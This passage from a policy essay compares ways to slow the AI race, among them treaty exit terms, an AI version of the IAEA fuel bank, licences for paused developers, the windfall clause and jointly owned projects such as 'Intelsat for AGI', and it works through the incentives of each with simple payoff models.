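The exit terms are unusually strict. A member may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a common condition in arms control treaties, but must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must help inspectors ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves, including by handing over or disabling its advanced chips. A country that leaves most treaties regains its freedom to act, but one leaving this treaty would first lose the means to race, so the remaining members would have less to fear from its departure. However,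 a government that was leaving in order to race would have a strong reason to ignore this requirement.

Members would deny advanced chips to non-members, including former members, and could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military force. These measures would lower b in the table, the payoff from racing while others hold back. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits lowered the equivalent payoff for countries that stayed outside it.

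The draft has no fund to compensate members that lose by joining. A country with few chips and little chance of winning the race gives up little and might accept that, but a country near the frontier gives up a great deal. Its protection against a member that cheats would depend on how quickly inspectors noticed and how willing the other members were to act. Threats of force might be believable against a small state but probably not against a nuclear power, and the two states the agreement most needs to restrain are both nuclear powers.

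## Guaranteed access to the technology for those who hold back

A country might be more willing to give up frontier development if it could still use what others build. Guaranteed access would spare the country from going without the technology, but it wouldn't replace the profit from selling the technology or the security of controlling it.

In the original payoff table, a developer that restrains while its rival races ends up 4 worse off than if it had raced too. Suppose the developer is a state, and that 2 of the 4 comes from its hospitals, companies and armed forces going without the best systems, 1 from lost profit and 1 from dependence on a foreign supplier. A promise of access can make up for at most the first 2. With that promise, the state must be 50 percent confident that its rival will also restrain before it does so itself, down from 67 percent. If the state sees an even chance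 that the supplier will break the promise, it needs 60 percent confidence. If a broken promise would also leave it 1 worse off than no promise, because it had dismantled its own programme in the meantime, it needs 64 percent, only slightly less than with no promise.

### The non-proliferation bargain and the fuel bank

The main precedent comes from nuclear energy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The states with nuclear weapons also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. (Some states without them rely on an ally's military protection as well, which is a different kind of guarantee.)

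The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent uranium-235, but the same kind of plant can enrich it to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. A state that says it can't rely on foreign fuel can therefore legally build most of what it needs for a bomb. In 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for assured fuel supplies so that fewer states would want such plants, and about a dozen proposals followed (Rauf 2015). President Eisenhower had suggested an international bank of nuclear material in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech.

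The reserve that the IAEA itself owns began with a conditional gift. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments gave another $100 million and the IAEA approved the plan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The IAEA LEU Bank* explains that Buffett wanted governments to show their support with money. He set a two-year deadline to put some pressure on them, then extended it by a year three times. The United States pledged $50 million, the European Union up to €24.4 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's $10 million completed the sum in March 2009. Buffett's offer had a threshold and a deadline, like an assurance contract, and it probably helped that every two dollars from governments would release one of his.

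The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Kazakhstan, the only country that offered to host it, signed an agreement in 2015 and charges one euro a year. The bank opened in October 2019, 13 years after Buffett's offer. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA says could power a large city for three years. That is enough for about three refuellings of a large reactor. By Rauf's count, the market supplies more than 380 refuellings a year.

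Under the IAEA's rules, a member state can buy from the bank only if:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted the fuel supply to one of its power plants;
- it can't get fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way;
- the IAEA's latest annual report found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material;
- the IAEA's board is not considering any problem with its inspections;
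- it has an agreement that opens all its declared nuclear material to inspection.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request qualifies. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank, may use the uranium only for power, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. The buyer does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

### Did the fuel bank change any state's choice?

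The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the plant that hosts the bank as saying that no state has ever drawn on it. Its supporters expected this, and an IAEA memo cited by the Arms Control Association described the bank as "designed to be used rarely". A successful fuel bank might never sell any fuel, just as deposit insurance that prevents a run pays no claims. But a bank that had no effect wouldn't sell any either, so evidence of whether the bank works has to come from states' decisions about enrichment.

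The United Arab Emirates, which looks like the best case for the fuel bank because it imports its reactor fuel and doesn't enrich, gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, a decade before the bank opened. Brazil began enriching uranium for civilian use also in 2009, and Argentina and South Africa have discussed doing so. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise* notes that some states have commercial reasons to enrich, since they own large uranium reserves and could sell a more valuable product. Guaranteed fuel doesn't replace the income those states could earn from enrichment.

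Former US senator Sam Nunn, who ran the Nuclear Threat Initiative, hoped in 2014 that the bank would support an agreement with Iran. Iran has reason to distrust foreign supply, because it bought a stake in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, in the 1970s and never received any fuel from it. In June 2026 negotiators were still discussing what to do with Iran's enriched uranium, and RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian. It is hard to name a state that gave up enrichment because of the bank. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026) reports that even Kazakhstan wants its own reserve, enough to supply its planned reactors for more than 100 years, though as a major uranium producer it can build one cheaply.

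An essay for the Century Foundation criticised fuel guarantees on the grounds that nuclear fuel is easy to buy and stockpile. It argued that talk of guarantees therefore exaggerates the danger of a cut-off and helps states justify plants that make no economic sense. It also questioned what customers would give in exchange for subsidised fuel. Buyers of IAEA fuel pay full price, which answers part of this objection, but they don't promise any restraint.

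Ta (2012) explained why many developing countries were suspicious. People at seminars on the subject sincerely believed that customers would have to renounce enrichment, and Ta had believed it too. They had so often felt pressure from supplier states that they didn't trust the assurances. Ta also pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, had tightened its rules in 2011. Ta asked who could promise that suppliers wouldn't one day tighten the bank's rules too.

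In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, worried instead that the bank would be too easy to use. He pointed out that one cannot tell from a finding about declared material whether a state has hidden other material. He also doubted that the director general could judge why a supply had stopped, since that usually means deciding who broke a contract, which can take arbitrators months or years.

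Stricter conditions make the bank safer but less useful as a guarantee. Suppliers are most likely to cut off a state whose nuclear programme they distrust, but that state is also the most likely to have an open case before the IAEA's board, which disqualifies it from using the bank. The bank therefore mainly protects states that suppliers have little reason to cut off.

### Sharing AI with those who don't build it

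*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI, led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and keep non-members from obtaining dangerous systems or the chips needed to build them. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burdens of the other two commitments. They could include subsidised use of models, computing capacity for running them, or cash. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, access to frontier chips and software.

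*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation GovAI, examines what states and companies could share and argues that sharing could slow a race by making it less harmful to lose. The table shows the main trade-offs, drawn from a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis, and how easily the provider could withdraw each benefit.

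| What the provider shares | What the recipient gains | Main drawback | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, data, training methods | The means to build its own AI | May spread dangerous capabilities | Not what it has delivered, though chips age |
| Use of finished models | Good tools without building them | Misuse, and dependence on the provider | At once if online, never if the recipient holds the weights |
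| Income | Money to spend as it likes | Hard to get companies and governments to pay, and gives no say over the technology | Future payments only |

Chips and training methods are a poor reward for holding back, because they help the recipient do what it has promised not to do. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which can tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing income avoids this problem, but a state that fears military weakness can't simply buy back the strength it has lost. Letting states use AI models is therefore the closest match to the fuel bank.

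O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights, so the provider needs to be able to cut off access. But the recipient wants a supply that nobody can cut off. Dennis and colleagues add that a state which has planned around shared benefits may be more vulnerable after losing them than if it had never had them. Low-enriched uranium partly avoids this conflict, because a buyer can run a reactor on it but can't make a bomb without enriching it further. A powerful model is much harder to provide in a form that is useful but harmless.

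Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a new international agency that would certify how each state regulates frontier AI. Only certified states could import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one, since many of its steps involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. But the scheme would reward states for regulating rather than for holding back, so a certified state could use its chips to race within the rules. It would do more to penalise states that race without regulation than to protect a state that holds back alone.

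Some American proposals apply the fuel bank's reasoning for competitive purposes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States support access to useful AI applications, partly so that other countries would feel less need for frontier-scale computing of their own.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva in July 2026, focuses more on the countries that would receive access. It proposes limiting binding rules to extreme dangers such as loss of control and leaving most other regulation to each state. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject even these narrow rules unless the same agreement includes access to the technology. Many countries in the Global South think the nuclear states never delivered what Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised, so Stauffacher writes that access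 must be "real, funded, and early" this time.

Stauffacher suggests helping countries adapt open models, pooling computing power by region, and funding open models such as Switzerland's Apertus as public goods. Open models are the most dependable form of access because nobody can withdraw one after a country has downloaded it. But racers can use them too, so they offer no particular reward for holding back. They also leave the restrainer some way behind if the racers keep their best systems private.

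### When suppliers cut off access

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only days after their release (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", so citizens of allied countries lost access too. Anthropic said it believed that officials had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*). The company disabled both models for all its customers (Day, 2026, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI*), presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

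About two weeks later, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). In Canada, Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026) described shock waves through the technology industry.

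The government seems to have acted out of concern for security, not to punish anyone. That is little help to a state that depends on the service. A security motive also weakens the case for guarantees in general, because a government is most likely to restrict the most capable models, which anyone holding back alone would most need.

Rules on chips have changed just as quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including friendly ones such as India, Israel and Poland. The Trump administration repealed it in May, before it took effect. It also stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, in April, then said in July that it would allow them again. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended replacing the repealed rule with revised country tiers and using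 chips as leverage over undecided states. But chips that can be withheld as leverage can't also be a dependable guarantee.

China, whose restraint would matter most to the United States, starts with less access than most countries. Dennis and colleagues found that none of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude was officially available there in January 2025.

Companies cut customers off too. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. The next month Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Access can also fail even when nobody chooses to withdraw it. According to Stauffacher, attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 interrupted banking, payments and transport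 in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

### A draw-down rule for AI

An AI version of the fuel bank would need rules as definite as the IAEA's. The right-hand column below illustrates what they might look like.

| | Fuel bank | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Inspections show no diversion and no open problem | Inspections show no training run above an agreed size |
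| Trigger | Supply interrupted, and no other source | Service down for three days, or a model on sale in the supplier's country for 30 days but not in the recipient's |
| Level | Standard reactor fuel | As good as any model the supplier's own customers can use |
| Delivery | After contract, payment and a rail journey | Within a day, from a copy already installed abroad |
| Who can refuse | The IAEA's director general, under fixed criteria | An international body, on grounds published in advance |

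Goldschmidt's objection about undeclared material applies to eligibility, because a clean inspection of a state's known data centres doesn't rule out a secret one. His objection to the trigger is easier to meet. The rule could ignore why the service had stopped, and a standard hourly test would show whether it had.

The level is harder to define for a model than for uranium, because uranium keeps for many years and a model is soon out of date. If a supplier stopped updating a reserve copy that was already three months behind, the copy would be 15 months behind a year later. The guarantee therefore depends on the supplier continuing to update the copy, even during a quarrel.

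A supplier would commit to less by promising a recipient whatever its own customers can use than by promising the best model in existence. In June 2026, this rule would not have helped foreigners while Anthropic's models were unavailable to everyone, but it would have started to protect them once American organisations regained access. A developer or its government might also keep its strongest system for internal use, and the rule would give the recipient no share of that advantage.

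Speed matters much more for AI services than for nuclear fuel. Reactors refuel every year or two, so a state can usually wait for a shipment. A hospital or payment system that relies on an AI service may be in trouble within hours, and model weights are useless without enough chips to run them. The fuel bank can be small because it is meant to help one plant at a time. A cut-off of AI services would hit a whole country at once, so the reserve would need enough computing power for all the country's essential uses, and most of it would sit idle. The supplier would also have to let its model weights, its most valuable files, leave its own country, and thieves or the host government might copy them.

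The history of the fuel bank shows how many parties can acquire a veto. Rauf describes how some supplier states wanted the right to approve each transfer of uranium they had sold to the bank. The IAEA refused, because customers would then have depended on the very states they feared might cut them off. But the approved model agreement still makes the fuel subject to the IAEA's obligations to the state it came from. The bank is also in Kazakhstan, which has no coast, so the uranium must cross Russia or China to reach a port.

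The supplier's government holds the most important veto over access to AI. Even if Anthropic had promised foreign customers uninterrupted service, it would still have had to obey the Commerce Department, so the government would have to make the promise too. Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance offers a model. Under the draft agreement at the IAEA, the supplier state promises not to interrupt enrichment services and demands nothing beyond international obligations and its published export standards. The promise would mean little if the government could invent new standards at will, so the standards need to be published, and the agreement needs a clause to stop the government from changing them mid-contract.

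### Licences for a paused company

A company that paused development could similarly ask for a licence to sell a rival's models under its own name during the pause. Whether it kept its customers would depend largely on the price.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year from customers and spends 40 serving them, leaving 60. If it pauses, half its customers leave for better models and it keeps 30. With a licence to those models, it retains customers who bring in 90. If it pays the supplier 60 percent of that revenue to run the models, it keeps 36.

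The supplier must also gain from the deal. If it is the only rival, it would win all the departing customers without the licence and earn 30 from them. With a 60 percent fee, it would earn only 24 (54 in fees, less 36 in running costs, plus 6 from the few customers who still move), so it would refuse. No fee would benefit both companies, because they are dividing the same 60. If there were two equally strong rivals, the supplier would win only half the departing customers without the licence and earn 15. With the licence it would earn 21, partly at the other rival's expense, so both parties to the deal would gain.

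On these numbers, the licence restores only 6 of the 30 the paused company loses. It does more to keep customers, since 90 percent stay instead of half, and that could matter more to a company that intends to resume. It doesn't restore the company's technical position. The supplier would probably forbid it to train its own models on the licensed model's answers, as Anthropic's terms forbade OpenAI, and would want the right to cancel, so the paused company would depend on the rival that gains most from its failure.

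Staff are harder to keep. Engineers who build products could work with a licensed model much as before, but researchers who want to train frontier systems might leave for a company still training them. Safety researchers might stay if the licence let them study the rival's model from the inside, which an ordinary customer can't do. Granting that access would cost the supplier little revenue, but it would have to trust a competitor with its secrets.

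Rivals might agree to such licences in advance, before anyone knew who would need one. Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, a developer whose model fails a safety test must be the first to stop. If every developer promised to license its models to whichever one had to stop, each would insure the others and be insured by them. But the leader would probably reach a danger threshold before the others, so it would expect to claim more often and might have to pay more.

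Antitrust law could be a serious obstacle. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug company may break the law by paying a would-be competitor to stay off the market. A cheap licence that lasts only as long as the paused company stays paused could look like the same arrangement. An ordinary licence at the market price, with no condition about pausing, would be much safer. But the supplier could refuse to renew it when the paused company needed it most.

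## Sharing the winner's gains and building jointly

A licence lets a paused company go on selling AI, but the winner of the race still keeps most of the profit and all of the control. Developers could instead promise to give away part of any enormous profit, which would narrow the gap between winning and losing. Or they could jointly own a single project, so that no one company wins the race.

### The windfall clause

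*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. A company would make the promise while such profits were still unlikely. The proposal aimed to ease unemployment and inequality, not to slow the race.

The donation rises in bands, like income tax. The bands depend on the company's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

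| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20 percent of the rest, which is $464 billion. The total of $488 billion is a little under 10 percent of its profit.

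O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what this promise would have cost a company in 2019. Assuming a 1 percent chance that the company would reach such profits by 2060 and then pay $488 billion every year, they put the expected cost at about $650 million, discounted at 10 percent a year. That was only about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause lawful, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could reasonably expect when they approved it.

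The promise has become much more expensive since then. On the same assumptions, a company that saw a 10 percent chance of reaching those profits within ten years would face an expected cost of roughly $190 billion. Leading developers may well think their chances are at least that good, so they probably can no longer sign cheaply.

### What the pledge does to a race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each firm's capability is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. The firm then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a firm down, so the winner is the firm with the highest capability minus safety.

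Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e to a firm, where e is the firms' "enmity". At e = 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth half as much to a firm as its own.

Suppose there are two firms, enmity is 0.5, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. The leader can then choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving its rival a reason to overtake. At that level, the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. A rival that accepts defeat has an expected payoff of half of 0.4, or 0.2. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would gain it nothing. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

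Now suppose both firms pledge a share of the prize to agreed good causes, and they value donated money 70 percent as much as money they keep.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The rival gains even though it receives no money from the winner, because the donations go to causes it values whoever wins. Losing therefore hurts it less, and it has less reason to cut corners to overtake. The leader can then be more careful, and it gains too, because a smaller prize that probably survives is worth more than a larger one that probably doesn't. The leader does best with a pledge of 68 percent, the smallest that makes the race completely safe. A full pledge leaves the winner and loser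 equally well off, much as in Tan's model, where an equal split removes the incentive to deploy first.

The clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would take about 10 percent of a $5 trillion profit, which in this example raises the chance of avoiding disaster by only 3 percentage points. A clause would have to take several times that share to make much difference to the race.

### When firms would sign, and when they would regret it

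Bova and colleagues first consider firms that decide before anyone knows who will lead. Their main case has two firms with an enmity of 0.5, and each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. A full pledge prevents disaster, so each firm then gets whatever the donated prize is worth to it. Both should therefore sign if they value donated money at least 58 percent as much as money they keep.

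A more dangerous race makes signing more attractive. With five firms instead of two, each expects a payoff of only 0.33 without a clause. Each should sign even if it valued a donated prize only a third as much as one it kept, and less than one a rival kept.

Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can benefit from its rivals' pledges without making one. This makes the clause an assurance contract, which any firm can block by refusing to sign. If the clause bound only those who signed, a signer that lost to a non-signer would get nothing in return for its promise.

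The pledge makes the race safer only if firms place some value on the donations. Otherwise, it shrinks the winner's and loser's payoffs in the same proportion, leaving the race just as dangerous and the firms poorer. Letting firms pick causes they like avoids this, but a winner that picks its own causes keeps some of the power that came with the money. The model assumes that winner and loser value the donations equally. If the winner values them more, the pledge narrows the gap between their payoffs by less.

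Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would abandon the pledge once they learned who was ahead. They find that signing is often more attractive at that stage than before, and conclude that an early pledge is credible. That conclusion seems too optimistic for a strong pledge. By the model's payoffs, a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can be perfectly safe without a pledge, so a pledge only costs it money. In the main case, the leader is that far ahead in 56 percent of races. If the firms had pledged everything and valued donations at 70 percent, the leader would gain by replacing the full pledge with a smaller one or none in about 68 percent of races.

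Firms are keener to sign a clause when the race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues nevertheless advise policymakers against increasing the danger to secure a clause, because if the talks then failed or produced only a weak one, everyone would be worse off than before.

### What developers have promised instead

No major developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI had something similar from 2019, when it set up a company that capped investors' returns and left anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* says the caps might ultimately have delivered trillions to the nonprofit. The nonprofit received shares instead, and will get some more if the company does very well. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign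 that opposed the restructuring.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approved. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund is an entity within the company and might give to nonprofits or pay money to "specific populations". Anthropic gave few details about which causes the fund would support. Each of its seven co-founders has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

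A 5 percent holding entitles the fund to 5 percent of any profits Anthropic pays out. If Anthropic paid out a profit of $1 trillion in the 2060 example, the fund would receive $50 billion, compared with about $7 billion under the windfall clause. On a profit of $5 trillion, it would receive $250 billion, compared with $488 billion. The fund would therefore share more than the clause until profits became extreme.

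Anthropic's promise does much less to slow the race, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do, and a rival that wins still keeps everything. Even if both firms in the earlier example pledged 5 percent, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise only from 40 to about 41 percent. The founders' pledges are much larger as a share of what they own. They may weaken the personal financial motive of the people who decide how fast to go, but they don't change the motives of the other shareholders.

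### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but it is unclear how committed the company is to this promise. In April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles that doesn't mention the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. In the new statement, OpenAI does expect to work sometimes with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

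OpenAI cannot quietly drop the Charter, because it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), as a condition of the restructuring, that the new company would publish it. Not For Private Gain argues that the company must also use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In September 2026 it called on OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on that mission and to describe any preparations for keeping it. The promise formally remains in place, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has prepared to keep it.

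OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI. It could always conclude that it was just as close, and the promise wouldn't apply. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A company that believes this could easily argue against joining its strongest rival.

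If OpenAI did keep the promise, the leader would benefit most. In the race model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 takes a 60 percent risk of disaster because its only rival might overtake. If that rival began to help instead, the leader could take every precaution. The Charter doesn't offer OpenAI any profit, votes or protection for its staff in return for giving up its own programme. OpenAI would have to negotiate these after the trigger, when it was losing and had little to bargain with. Its investors would probably resist unless they received shares in the rival, which would turn assistance into something close to a merger.

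### One project with many owners

Governments could agree on ownership beforehand. Proposals often take the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for a less discussed model, Intelsat, which set up the first global system of communications satellites. Like AGI, satellites had both commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively sets out a detailed plan it calls "Intelsat for AGI".

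| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European states at first | The United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia | Nine founders, and others that buy shares |
| Votes | One per member | By expected use, with 60.1% for the United States | By shares, with 52% for the United States |
| Major decisions | Depends on the matter | US votes plus another 12.5% | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
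| What members receive | Published research and no profit | Satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to inventions | Profit in proportion to investment, and the right to buy the best chips |
| Rival projects | Allowed | Not allowed at first | Only with permission, above a set size |

Intelsat's first members accepted American control partly because they expected it to weaken. The founding agreement of 1964 was temporary, and its replacement in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40 percent. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade.

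The United States invited other countries to share ownership of Intelsat, although it could have built the system alone, because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. European governments had considered building a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leader may share control and that countries without a serious programme will accept a minority stake. It is much weaker evidence about countries with a strong programme.

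The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share secret intelligence, and the last four provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. The eight founders other than the United States would hold 15 percent between them, 10 percent would go to all countries that keep the rules, and 23 percent would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but not vote. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but it would need allies to decide when to deploy a model or what values to train into it.

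### Who would give up a programme for a share?

In an invented example, a leader has a 70 percent chance of winning a race and a laggard has a 30 percent chance. The prize is worth 100, but the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The leader therefore expects 56 and the laggard 24. A joint project has a 5 percent chance of disaster, so its expected value is 95. The leader gains by joining if its share is above about 59 percent, and the laggard gains if its share is above about 25 percent. These minimum shares add up to less than 100 percent, so some split benefits both.

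If the race had a 50 percent chance of disaster, the leader would expect only 35 and the laggard 15. The leader would then accept any share above 37 percent, and the laggard any share above 16 percent. A higher chance of disaster widens the range of acceptable deals, as it does for the windfall clause. On these numbers, a leader offered 52 percent would accept only if it thought a race had more than about a 29 percent chance of disaster.

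Intelsat for AGI offers far less to a strong laggard. China would not be a founder, although it could join later. As a non-member that kept the rules, it would share in the 10 percent, half of which is split equally among countries and half by population. With about 17 percent of the world's people, China would get a little under 1 percent. Even if it also bought every share on sale, it would hold about 24 percent, slightly less than the laggard in the first example would accept.

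The plan serves a country much better if it has no frontier programme or could easily stop one. A non-member that verifiably trains no model above 10^27 operations, and doesn't attack members, would get shares, cheap access to models and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI. These terms raise the payoff for restraint and lower the payoff for racing, but only once the project exists.

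*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes stricter rules and more equal rewards. Only the consortium, MAGIC, would be allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would ban every other training run above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. MAGIC would be open to all countries and share the benefits equitably among them. Sharing early products, such as medical discoveries, with one more country would cost almost nothing.

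Equal sharing appeals to a country that would otherwise have no part in AGI, but it offers little to the leader. If 100 members split the 95 in the example equally, the leader would get less than 1, compared with the 56 it expects from racing. To agree, it would have to care about avoiding disaster for reasons well beyond its own profit. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

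Belfield suggests a way to begin a joint project without asking anyone to stop their own. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot, buying the next generation of chips for a shared cluster and hiring companies to work on it, as they did to build the F-35 fighter. If the pilot went well, the remaining frontier projects would join. Companies could then see that the joint project works before giving up their own. Until they join, though, the pilot adds another competitor to the race.

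Joint ownership could begin on the stock market. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in an AGI company. One reader thought this could work if the company had to spend most of the money on safety and the early shareholders gave up much of their control.

A developer that planned to pause could use shares in a similar way to insure itself. The paused company in the licence example lost 30 a year to its only rival. If it owned 20 percent of that rival, it would recover 6 of the 30, as much as the licence restored. However, competition law limits such holdings between direct competitors, and a pause long enough to need insurance might also attract a lawsuit.

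### Four objections

A single project concentrates power, because whoever controls an AI that outclasses all others may control much else. Forethought considers this a serious disadvantage compared with well-regulated private companies, but argues that an international project is safer than a purely American one because each member has reason to demand checks on the others. It proposes giving the leaders of every founding country switches that can shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. This argument is persuasive only if the switches would still work in a crisis. An American government that wanted to take over might start by disabling them, and half of the computing power would be on its own soil.

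A joint project may also speed up development. Forethought proposes that it fund training runs three to ten times as large as any company would attempt, to stay far ahead of competitors. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner, in exchange for a developer with enough of a lead to stop at dangerous moments. That trade makes sense if the project has no close rival. If China kept racing, the members would have sped up the technology and would still be afraid to pause. Hausenloy and colleagues avoid this by having MAGIC start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger models only after proving those safe.

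Thieves would also have a single target that contained the work of many countries. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would isolate its computers from the internet, divide researchers into separate groups and vet them closely. They point out that the American military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946 with 130,000 people working on it. That is a poor precedent, since Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb. Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. This may not be technically feasible, and it would protect stored weights better than a model in daily use. Several companies now guard weights separately, though, so thieves already have several targets.

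Countries left out of a joint project may feel threatened and start a rival one. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the ban and share the benefits, while restricting who works on the most advanced systems. Forethought considers a UN-led global project more legitimate but less feasible and more likely to deadlock. It would instead reward non-members that hold back. These rewards may satisfy most countries, but they are least convincing to China, which has the most to give up and the best chance of succeeding alone.

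### Pooling resources and taxing the gain

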